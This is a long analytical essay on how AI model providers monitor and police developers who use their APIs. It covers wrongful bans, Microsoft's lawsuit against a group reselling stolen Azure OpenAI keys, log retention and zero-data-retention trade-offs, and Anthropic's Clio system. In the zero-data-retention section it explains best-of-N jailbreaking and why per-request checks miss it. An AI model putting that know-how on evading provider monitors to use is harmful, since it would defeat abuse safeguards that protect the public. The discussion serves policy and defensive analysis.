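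### When the provider is wrong

The 42,000 reversals show that providers cut off accounts by mistake, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those accounts belonged to developers or how long the developers waited to regain access. Press reports of individual cases mostly concern subscribers, such as a Chinese passport holder who passed one identity check but lost the account after a second check 12 days later. That ban may have been correct, since outsiders don't know what other evidence Anthropic had.

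Suppose OpenAI wrongly cut off the homework app's access to its model for a week. A service with a promised availability of 99.9% can be down for just under nine hours a year, and a week is about 19 times that. If it happened just before exams, many of the students would not return. A large company might have a named contact at OpenAI who could fix the problem in an afternoon, but a two-person start-up would probably be waiting for a reply from support.

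The developer could protect the business by preparing a second provider's model in advance. This takes more than changing a few lines of code, because another model may respond differently to the same system prompt. The AI tutor that now refers questions about skipping meals to an adult might start offering diet plans again. A developer who switches in a hurry, with students complaining, is unlikely to test for that, so a wrongful ban can make a safe product more dangerous.

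Developers also need to know what they did wrong. *Urgent response to API policy warning need clarification*, a reply to a developer who had received a policy warning, refuses to identify the requests that caused it. It suggests that the content may have broken the rules, an end user may have typed something forbidden, or the product may lack safeguards. A developer who received this answer would have learned almost nothing about the cause of the warning. The document's origin is unclear, so it is poor evidence of any provider's usual practice.

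Providers have a reason to be vague. If they disclosed the exact phrase that triggered a classifier, the makers of harmful products would remove it and carry on. But a provider could give the time and safety identifier of each suspicious request without revealing how the classifier works. The homework app's developer could then find the conversations in its own records. A malicious developer would also learn which requests were flagged, but that is less useful than knowing why.

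A better compromise for serious but uncertain cases might be to restrict the account while the appeal is pending. OpenAI could cap the number of requests or hold every answer for additional checks. A tutoring app would be slow under these restrictions, but students could still use it. This wouldn't be appropriate for a product built to undress people in photographs, because even a few more outputs could do harm.

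### Where a banned developer can go

A developer who loses an account can keep the product running by opening another account with the same provider, switching to a competitor, buying access through an intermediary, or downloading a model and running it on rented computers. FoloToy, for example, already offered its customers models from several companies.

Anthropic warns in its filing that some users could return through replacement accounts. A provider may notice such a return if the developer reuses a payment card or system prompt, but it can't see a developer who has moved to a competitor. A provider that measured its success by how few banned developers came back would therefore overestimate how much harm it had prevented.

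How much a developer loses by moving from an API to a downloaded model depends on the product. A fake-review business needs a few plausible sentences about a hotel, which many downloadable models can write. A tool that finds flaws in software may need the strongest model available, and its maker may have no good substitute. The developer also has to rent suitable hardware, have the skill to keep it working, and pay for it during quiet hours, whereas an API customer pays only for usage.

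Critics of bans can reasonably argue that it is sometimes better to keep monitoring a harmful product than to close its account, because bans drive the worst products to downloaded models. While a product uses a provider's API, the provider can read its traffic, collect evidence and perhaps warn victims. No provider can do this once the product runs on a downloaded model, and the developer can also remove that model's trained refusals.

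That argument is convincing for a short investigation, such as one into who is behind a network of accounts. As a general policy, it would require the provider to keep supplying a product it knows is harmful in the hope of learning something. It also depends on most banned developers rebuilding their products. Only five builders replaced a GPT that OpenAI had removed from its store, even though a GPT takes minutes to make, far less time than an API product. Some of the others may have moved to another company's platform, where the researchers weren't looking, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

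Bans are probably least effective against malicious developers, who most need to be stopped. A developer who expected to be caught may have a second account ready, so the provider has to make it hard to come back, which can require measures beyond its own systems. A careless developer with a real brand, paying customers and a carefully adjusted system prompt has a lot to lose and will usually fix the product to avoid a ban, so the provider can give a warning first.

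### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content with the Azure OpenAI Service. The keys had come from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Developers sometimes publish a key by accident, for instance in code they post online, and anyone who finds it can send requests at their expense.

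Closing accounts was a poor remedy because the accounts belonged to customers whose keys had been stolen. Microsoft could cancel one key, but the thieves could switch to another customer's.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools that enabled the abuse. Providers adapted the tools and resold them, often at several levels of service and price. Users then made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The network also gave its customers detailed instructions for making such images and other illicit content.

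In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft says in its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* that it brought the case to protect itself, its customers and the public. The lawsuit let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, which it had no power to do as a provider. The court authorized the seizure through a temporary restraining order and an injunction, and the filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

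In channels that Microsoft was monitoring, the group's members speculated about which of them the lawsuit referred to. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to those lawyers and blamed their own associates. One email said that a proxy service, which passed requests through stolen keys, had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the email's author had an interest in making a rival look important.

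By late February, Microsoft had identified several members and named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

In its history of such actions, Microsoft says it seized the domains the group used to sell access, which cut off the group's income. It mentions no arrest, conviction or damages in this case. The omission is probably meaningful, because Microsoft reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other cases in the same history. Law360's summary of the lawsuit shows no final judgment either.

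Microsoft took the panic in the group's channels as proof that legal action deters abuse. The action may have frightened these particular people, but Microsoft gives no figures for stolen-key abuse before and after the seizure. It did report a figure for Storm-1152, the seller of fake accounts, where seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

The Storm-2139 case also shows that substitutes do not always satisfy people. In 2024, anyone could already download an image model, and running one would have carried far less legal risk than stealing access from Microsoft's customers. The group's customers still paid for the stolen access, perhaps because the pictures were better or because someone else had done the technical work.

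Google has since used the courts in a similar way. A federal judge in New York barred an alleged Chinese cybercrime operation from using Gemini and other AI tools to run text-message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Google could have closed the group's Gemini accounts without a court order, but the order also covers AI tools that Google doesn't control. However, an American court will have trouble enforcing it against people in China.

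Few harmful products will justify this much effort. Microsoft took about five months to get from the first stolen keys to a lawsuit, and it has a standing unit of investigators and lawyers for such cases. A provider is unlikely to sue a small fake-review business, and would first have to find out who runs it.

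## What monitoring costs in privacy and confidentiality

A provider that wants to check a complaint or investigate a developer needs some record of its traffic. Nearly all of that traffic comes from people who have not broken any rules, and much of it is private.

### Whose words the provider keeps

If the fourteen-year-old using the homework app tells the tutor that a classmate is pregnant, the provider has a record of a secret from a child who never agreed to its terms and probably doesn't know its name. The developer can name the provider in its privacy policy, but few people read those. The classmate is worse off, since nobody asked for her consent and she has no way of learning that the record exists.

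Monitoring can also expose developers' confidential information. A system prompt may represent months of work, and a request from a coding tool may contain a company's unreleased source code. In June 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's retention rule would have exposed its private questions. Some of Anthropic's customers handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. If a provider's employee read one of those records, the customer might have broken its own obligations, even if the employee found nothing wrong.

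### AI Dungeon

An early conflict over this kind of scrutiny involved AI Dungeon, a text game made by Latitude. Players typed what their character did, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote what happened next. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

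Latitude introduced a filter and planned to have people read the stories it flagged. Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered the filter. Others objected to strangers reading sexual fiction that they had thought was private and that involved only adults. Meanwhile, a security researcher disclosed a flaw, since fixed, that had given outsiders access to players' stories. The researcher found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000 stories.

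OpenAI had good reason to intervene, and the monitoring had found something that no reviewer could have seen before launch. But most of the harm to privacy fell on players who had not written forbidden scenes. The filter made mistakes, and correcting them required people to read more private stories. Later in 2021, Latitude stopped reviewing unpublished stories and concentrated on preventing the AI from writing the forbidden scenes. A filter on the model's output can also block a scene by mistake, but nobody has to read the story when that happens.

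### How long the logs last

Providers keep API traffic for weeks so that software or staff can review it later. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days and uses them only to enforce its policies, not to train models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models. Three of the four providers below offer some customers zero data retention (ZDR) or something close to it.

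| Provider | How long it keeps prompts and answers | Who may read them | What zero data retention changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | OpenAI staff; its data guide gives no detailed conditions for the default logs | Keeps prompts and answers out of the logs, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic | 30 days for its most capable models; up to two years for flagged content | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | Ends storage after the reply, except for flagged content and legal duties |
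| Google (Gemini API) | 55 days | Authorised employees, after a flag | Google's monitoring page describes no such option |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Probably up to 30 days | Authorised employees, after a flag | Approved customers can stop storage for abuse monitoring |

Microsoft's data retention limit is the least certain. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Simon (2025), a customer, pointed out that the company's privacy page promised a 30-day limit in September 2024 but no longer mentioned it by February 2025. IntuitionLabs, a secondary source, still gives 30 days.

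Anthropic's default retention policy for models other than its most capable ones is unclear. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not retain conversations with these models by default, but the setting that customers use to turn on 30-day retention is called "standard". Customers who care whether their conversations are retained by default should get the answer in their contract.

### Exceptions for the most capable models

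Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models that need extra safeguards because they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. They are the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. Since June 9, 2026, customers have generally had to accept 30 days' data retention to use them, even if they had zero data retention (ZDR) before. A customer can turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in its others.

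Anthropic has published more about its access controls for these logs than about most of its monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the conversations by default. To read them, a reviewer needs a reason, such as an automated flag. The reviewer cannot alter or suppress the record of each access. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

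As a temporary exception to the rule, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications until it finishes a system that stores the data on the customer's side. A bank's internal coding assistant could qualify, but the homework app would not because it serves the public. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers.

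In August, OpenAI said it expected to serve its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule. But OpenAI's documentation allows exceptions. If OpenAI notifies a customer in writing beforehand, it can make a model ineligible for zero data retention and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs, which no person may read unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can also let staff read whatever its classifiers flag. The two companies' policies are therefore closer than the announcements suggest, though OpenAI decides customer by customer and Anthropic applies a general rule.

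### What a provider can detect without stored text

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's software still reads every request. It can block an answer as the model writes it and scan uploaded images for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI promises only to exclude customer content from its logs, which seems to allow it to keep classifier scores.

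A provider could count each developer's flags without having the original text of the requests. If an account collected far too many flags, the provider would know that something was probably wrong, but it could not read the flagged requests to find out whether the developer ran a malware service or taught a course on computer security.

Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate when a customer has opted out of human review. Accuracy suffers more when misuse only shows up across many requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing checks for zero data retention customers judge each interaction on its own. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of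 success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. Software that discards each prompt after judging it might detect only a series of mildly odd requests. A provider that could read the prompts together would notice one person asking for the same thing 300 times.

Stored text also lets a provider check reports from outsiders, such as a parent's note of what a talking toy said and when. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider would have no text to search, and if the toymaker denied the report, the provider would have to buy the toy and test it.

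The fake-review business would have trouble getting ZDR, because OpenAI and Anthropic both require approval and direct applicants to their sales teams. The customers who get it tend to be large companies with lawyers, but their end users may still misuse the model. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of content logging responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Someone who steals a ZDR customer's key also gets that customer's privacy. Anthropic cites stolen credentials as one reason for monitoring, since a thief is difficult to recognise without knowing how the account is normally used.

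Even customers approved for ZDR may leave more data with the provider than they realise. Anthropic's ZDR does not cover files that a developer uploads in advance, which Anthropic keeps until the developer deletes them or they expire. It also doesn't cover large batches of requests, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days. ZDR customers can still use both features. If the homework app uploaded photographs of students' worksheets this way, Anthropic would store them despite the agreement.

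ZDR also may not protect flagged conversations, which are often the most sensitive. Anthropic may keep them for up to two years. A student who asked the tutor about a dangerous chemical for a chemistry lesson might have that conversation kept much longer than one who asked about the French Revolution. OpenAI's exception for ZDR customers is narrower. The company keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, because the law requires it to report such material.

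### The New York Times order

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most ChatGPT plans and also API customers without zero data retention (ZDR).

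OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26. By then, an answer that the homework app had requested on the order's first day would have been stored for 136 days instead of at most 30. OpenAI continued to hold some data dating from April to September, under legal restrictions. The student had no contract with OpenAI and no dispute with the newspaper, and would probably never have heard about the order.

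In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT, not from products built on the API, but a court could similarly demand API logs in another case. Removing names would not fully protect the people described in those logs. If a student had described a pregnant classmate, her school and the week she stopped attending, people at that school could still recognise the classmate.

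The preservation order didn't apply to API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. This is the best argument for ZDR, and it holds even for customers who trust the provider completely. Access controls and tamper-proof logs restrain employees, but the company can still be forced to hand over the data it stores.

### How Clio groups conversations

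A provider that keeps conversations can still reduce how many of them people read. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. The system, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), lets analysts see what large numbers of people use Claude for without opening individual chats.

Claude first extracts attributes such as language and subject from each conversation. It also writes a short summary, following instructions to omit names and other private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses those numbers to group summaries on similar subjects.

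Claude next reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for it, again without private details. Clio drops any group below a minimum size, because a subject that only a few people discussed might identify them. Claude finally checks the descriptions and removes those that could still identify somebody. Analysts then browse the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. The student's message might be one of thousands in a group about advice on friendships, or it might be dropped with a group that was too small.

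To test Clio, the researchers generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This suggests that Clio can reliably show what people talk about. The test didn't measure how much abuse Clio finds, and artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones.

However, Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for manipulating search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also revealed errors in the ordinary classifiers, which had, for example, flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs and missed some violations in translation requests.

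Clio's privacy protection weakens when Anthropic uses it for enforcement. In the research version, analysts can't trace a group of conversations back to the users. For safety investigations, Anthropic has also run Clio on part of its API traffic, excluding customers with zero data retention, and a small number of authorised staff can link those results to accounts. They need that link to know which accounts to suspend. Clio therefore reduces how much staff read before they have a suspect, but it gives the suspect little protection after that.

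Clio is also better at finding networks of accounts than single products. If its minimum group size counts accounts, a fake-review business that sends 50,000 requests under one API key counts as one account and falls below the minimum, so Clio doesn't show it. Lowering the minimum would reveal the business, but also small groups of innocent people.

Clio hides conversations only from Anthropic's analysts. Claude still reads every one, and the originals remain in storage, so a court could demand them. Clio's privacy depends on Claude following instructions to leave out private details, and on tests of how well it does so. It lacks the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data.

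### Identity documents

A provider that asks developers for passports risks a leak that could harm them for longer than a leak of their prompts. A prompt may be embarrassing for a few years, but a passport can remain valid for ten years and shows a face its holder can't change.

Anthropic leaves the images with its verification company, Persona, and doesn't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic staff can open a record through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the images only to verify identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, not for training. It decides how long Persona keeps them, but its public explanation gives no period. A break-in at Anthropic would not directly expose the images, but a verification company is an attractive target because it holds documents for many clients.

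Companies have exposed such data before. 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* (2024) reported that AU10TIX, an identity verification firm, had left login credentials exposed online for more than a year. The credentials gave access to a system containing names, dates of birth and pictures of identity documents. AU10TIX said it had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

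In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that someone had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photographs. Many of these users had sent the photographs to appeal against decisions about their age. The breach did not involve developers seeking access to an AI model, but it is a warning for model providers. Staff who handle appeals need to see the documents that led to the dispute, so those documents can spread beyond the company that first collected them.

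Leaked documents also make identity checks less effective, because each breach exposes more IDs that a banned developer could use to return. Requiring a live selfie makes a stolen picture harder to use. A provider could limit the damage from a breach by keeping the result of each check and deleting the images soon afterwards.

The provider would still need to recognise a passport that somebody had already used, as OpenAI must do to enforce its rule of one organisation per person. Scrambling the passport number with a standard hash function before storing it would give little protection. If the number has nine digits, there are only a billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in about a second and find the match. To prevent this, the provider would need to add a secret key to the calculation and store that key separately.

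### The provider's role in data protection law

The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives a company different duties depending on its role. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, while a *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. Anthropic describes itself as a processor for the Claude API, so the developer is normally the controller. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic says the cloud company is the processor. For the ID checks, Anthropic is the controller.

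Abuse monitoring fits poorly into the GDPR's division between controllers and processors. A developer might send a provider a student's question about the French Revolution to get an answer, but the provider stores it to enforce its own usage policy. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A provider could argue that the developer instructed it to monitor by agreeing to the monitoring in the contract. That argument is weaker the more freely the provider decides what to look for and how long to keep the text.

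The distinction matters to the student because a controller needs its own legal basis for using the data and generally has to tell people about that use. The student can also ask a controller for a copy of the data or for its deletion. But the provider might hold only a safety identifier and be unable to tell which conversations belong to the student. The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone, so the student would do better to ask the developer, who knows which identifier belongs to which account.

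The law sets no fixed number of days for keeping abuse logs, but a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Google keeps its logs 25 days longer than OpenAI for much the same purpose, and Google's monitoring page doesn't explain why. There may be a good reason, since a longer window would help Google catch slow-moving abuse, but outsiders can't judge this without evidence of what Google finds in the extra days of logs.

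Rules about where data is stored can reduce monitoring as a side effect. API customers who want OpenAI to store their content in Europe must first get approval for one of its special retention arrangements. Two of these arrangements keep customer content out of the ordinary abuse logs.

### Keeping the text with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to business customers' objections by changing where the text is stored. OpenAI began introducing its version, Private Safety Processing, on September 22, 2026, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account of the technical guide by the consultancy Convective. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or the system samples it, the system encrypts the text and saves it for 30 days in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI keeps only an index and a pointer to the record. If the customer turns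 on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the record.

Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but not what anybody wrote, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and can choose to show OpenAI the text to contest the decision.

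Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards service sends flags to the customer's own staff and keeps activity data in the customer's cloud storage. The customer can also choose to use its own encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm that chooses this arrangement also has to find people to handle the alerts.

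OpenAI's design works better when the customer's own product is the problem, because OpenAI still learns that something is wrong. A dishonest customer might break the rules by deleting the stored records early, but the index should show that they are missing. A false alarm about an honest customer is harder to handle. A penetration-testing firm, for example, might have to choose between losing access to the model and showing OpenAI its client's security flaws.

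In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes stronger technical guarantees. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator can't look into, and remote attestation lets a customer verify which software is running there. Customers would then not have to rely on a promise that employees won't look at their data. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the remaining difficulties. An update could change what the monitor looks for, so customers would need a way to check each new version.

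### Sending and storing less

Small developers can send the provider less personal data without these systems. The homework app could remove students' names before sending their questions, because the model can explain the French Revolution without them. A filter would catch "my name is Anna" more reliably than "my sister, who teaches at the school by the station", but even an imperfect one would leave fewer names in the provider's logs.

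The hashed identifiers that OpenAI recommends help for the same reason, but they have a weakness that developers can easily overlook. If a developer uses only a standard hash function, anyone who knows a student's email address can hash it the same way and look for the matching identifier. Adding a secret key prevents this, but then the same person has unrelated identifiers in different products, and a provider can't use them to follow an abuser from one product to another. For a homework app, privacy seems more important than being able to do that.

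Developers can also check messages before passing them on. They know their users' ages and can judge context that a provider would have to guess at. These checks don't help if the developer is malicious, and they can be intrusive even if the developer is honest, as AI Dungeon's players complained. They reduce what the provider logs only if the provider agrees to store less in return.

The new storage arrangements mainly serve large organisations. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Students using the homework app share much more personal information than most bank employees would, yet OpenAI's API keeps their conversations in the ordinary 30-day logs by default.

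A provider could apply part of OpenAI's new design to everyone by storing only flagged exchanges and a random sample. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the classifier flagged about 51,000. With a random 1% of the traffic added, the provider would keep about 150,000 exchanges and discard more than 98% of the text. A fake-review business that wrote 300 reviews a day would still leave about 90 in the sample each month, probably with the same system prompt attached, which should be enough for someone examining the account. But if a parent reported something a toy had said, and the classifier had missed that conversation, the provider would have only about a 1% chance of still having any given answer.

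## Why a provider might look away

A provider that stores little text knows little about its customers, and it can also choose not to examine the text it does store. Investigating a suspicious account takes staff time, and if the investigation finds harm, the provider may have to drop a paying customer. A company that cared only about money would therefore sometimes choose not to investigate.

### The provider's sum

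A simple model has the provider act against a suspicious customer only when

*p* × *L* > *m* + *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the customer's product causes a scandal, and *L* is what the scandal would cost the provider. The provider's margin on the customer, *m*, is what the customer pays minus the cost of serving it, and *c* is the cost of investigating.

Take two invented customers, each with a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss. An investigation costs $20,000 in both cases.

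| | Small customer | Large customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from a scandal | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Margin lost by dropping the customer | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of investigating | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost of acting | $22,000 | $520,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Act | Look away |

The provider would drop a customer that sells a harmful product only if its margin on that customer were below $180,000. It could therefore drop one company for selling fake reviews and keep another that sells the same reviews but pays it more.

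This model overstates the cost of investigating because it treats the margin as lost whenever the provider investigates, whereas a customer who turns out to be innocent will normally stay. Suppose one in ten customers with a certain pattern of flags has a harmful product, and each harmful product has a one in five chance of causing a scandal. The overall chance of a scandal is still 2%. But investigating the large customer now costs $20,000 plus a one in ten chance of losing the $500,000 margin, or $70,000 on average. That is well below the expected loss of $200,000 from a scandal, so the provider should investigate. Looking away would pay only if the margin were above $1.8 million.

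The provider would have a reason not to investigate a customer worth $3 million. Even if it knew the product was harmful, the expected loss would be only $2 million, so a provider that cared only about money would keep the customer. An investigation would only create a record that a court might read later.

The chance of a scandal also depends on the customer's size. Journalists have more to find when a toy is in a million homes than when it is in a hundred homes. If the large customer's chance of causing a scandal were 6% instead of 2%, the provider would do better to act under the simple model, by $600,000 to $520,000. However, a fake-review business can grow large without becoming much more visible.

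The model's most serious omission is harm that the provider never pays for. Suppose fake reviews led 20,000 people to book bad hotels and each lost $50. The total harm would be $1 million, but *L* would include none of it, because hardly anyone would sue over $50 and the guests wouldn't know which AI model wrote the reviews.

Better monitoring software lowers *c*, which affects the provider's incentive most when the customer is small. Investigating makes up about 90% of the cost of acting against the small customer in the table, but less than 4% for the large one. Even if investigating the large customer were free, the provider would have nearly as much reason to look away.

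### Whether large customers get easier treatment

Providers openly treat large customers differently. In 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said that the company typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to ensure that they follow its terms and that their products are safe at scale. Such a contract could be more lenient than the standard one, or stricter, for example by requiring the partner to run its own monitoring. Outsiders can't tell which because the contracts are private. Klyman warns that a model's maker and its clients may know which uses are allowed while regulators and the public do not.

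A provider can also change a rule that blocks a sale, so that there is no longer a violation to detect. Klyman notes that in January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

The clearest written example of this reasoning comes from advertising. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. According to one document, the income from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the likely cost of a settlement with regulators. Meta replied that the documents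 gave a selective picture, that the 10% estimate was too broad, and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit.

Those are nearly the terms of the inequality, and the company that wrote them down had good data on both sides of it. A model provider has far fewer customers than Meta has advertisers and can learn more about each one, but nothing about selling API access prevents it from reasoning the same way.

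Former employees of AI companies have said little about individual API customers. The most relevant account is by Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI. In a *New York Times* essay in October 2025, he described a 2021 case that appears to be AI Dungeon. He recalled that after months of internal debate, OpenAI banned the use of its models for erotic purposes, so the company did confront a well-known customer. Adler also argued that OpenAI had since given too little attention to known risks, and asked it to regularly publish figures on users' mental health so that people would not have to rely on its assurances.

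Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, complained when he left in May 2024 that safety had come second to new products. This was mainly a complaint about research priorities, and it doesn't show how OpenAI treated developers. The lack of more specific testimony is weak evidence that nothing happened, because until May 2024 OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

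A provider could settle much of this question by using its own records to compare how quickly it acted against low-paying and high-paying accounts with similarly serious violations. No major provider has published such a comparison.

### What the Transparency Index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, based at Stanford University, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about 100 subjects. Its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), covered ten companies. Its criteria included whether each company disclosed how it enforced its usage policy, gave users a reason when it acted against them, and disclosed a way to appeal.

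*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall comes from a different group of companies and harder questions, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse.

Five of the indicators concern usage policies, and companies met 69% of them on average. The average is this high partly because every company said who may use its model and what for, which earned each one two of the five points. The other three points were for explaining how the company enforces its policy, publishing statistics on enforcement, and describing how the rules vary by region. On these, the 13 companies together earned 19 of a possible 39 points.

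Anthropic earned all five points, and Google and Amazon each earned four. OpenAI earned three, so it must have missed at least one of the two enforcement points. Meta earned two, so it must have missed both. Microsoft declined to take part.

OpenAI had also become less forthcoming. For the 2024 edition, it pointed to a description of its reviewers and classifiers, its warnings, suspensions and bans, and its investigations of unusual API traffic. A year later, the equivalent document for its o3 model mentioned little more than that the model could refuse to make an image. This comparison may exaggerate the change, because OpenAI has since described its safety checks in detail in its developer guides. But the guides give no figures on how often OpenAI carries out these checks.

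Wan and colleagues also scored companies on how much they disclose about the use of their models after release, including the leading outside products built on them. The average score was 29%. OpenAI scored 14% and xAI zero, while IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, each scored 86%. The scores measure disclosure, so a low one doesn't mean that a company fails to investigate. But the range suggests that a company can disclose much more than most do without ruining its business.

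The large American companies scored close to the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one, and that publishing evidence of risks could expose them to lawsuits. If a provider reported how many harmful products it had missed, it would look bad beside a competitor that reported nothing, and injured users could cite the provider's figures in court.

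### Reasons to look anyway

For the biggest providers, $10 million may be too low an estimate of the loss. If a scandal cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue 0.25% of that revenue, it would lose $50 million. A 2% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $1 million, about twice the cost of acting against the large customer in the table. Banks and hospitals are especially likely to leave a supplier they no longer trust.

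How often this happens is uncertain. The publicity about FoloToy's bear reached several continents, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI lost much business over it. A provider may also expect its competitors to have similar scandals, in which case customers would have no better provider to switch to.

Anthropic gave up income when it restricted or closed accounts that had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue, which a company that always looked away would not have done. But it had already collected that revenue by the time it acted, and its stock-market filing doesn't separate large customers from small ones.

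On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause is some of the best evidence against a purely financial explanation, because a new model is usually the most valuable thing a provider has to sell. But it applies only to future models. A toymaker can still run a talking bear on a cheap model that is already available, and the pause gives Anthropic no added reason to look for it.

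Money is only part of the reason providers work on safeguards. They also employ people who chose the job because they want to prevent harm, and those people decide which accounts to open. Their influence depends on what happens when an investigator recommends closing a large account and a sales manager objects. Providers could let the safety team settle such disputes, or require both sides to put their reasons in writing.

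### When enforcement also serves the business

Providers can also have the opposite problem, enforcing rules eagerly because doing so hurts a competitor. In April 2024, 16 of the 30 policies that Klyman studied banned customers from using the models to build a competing service, and another six specifically banned training other models on the outputs. These rules protect the provider's business, but providers enforce them through the same contracts and the same power to cut off access as the rules against fraud or weapons.

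OpenAI's dispute over Cursor shows how hard it can be to separate the motives. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers use AI models from several companies. On August 14, 2026, it became part of SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12.

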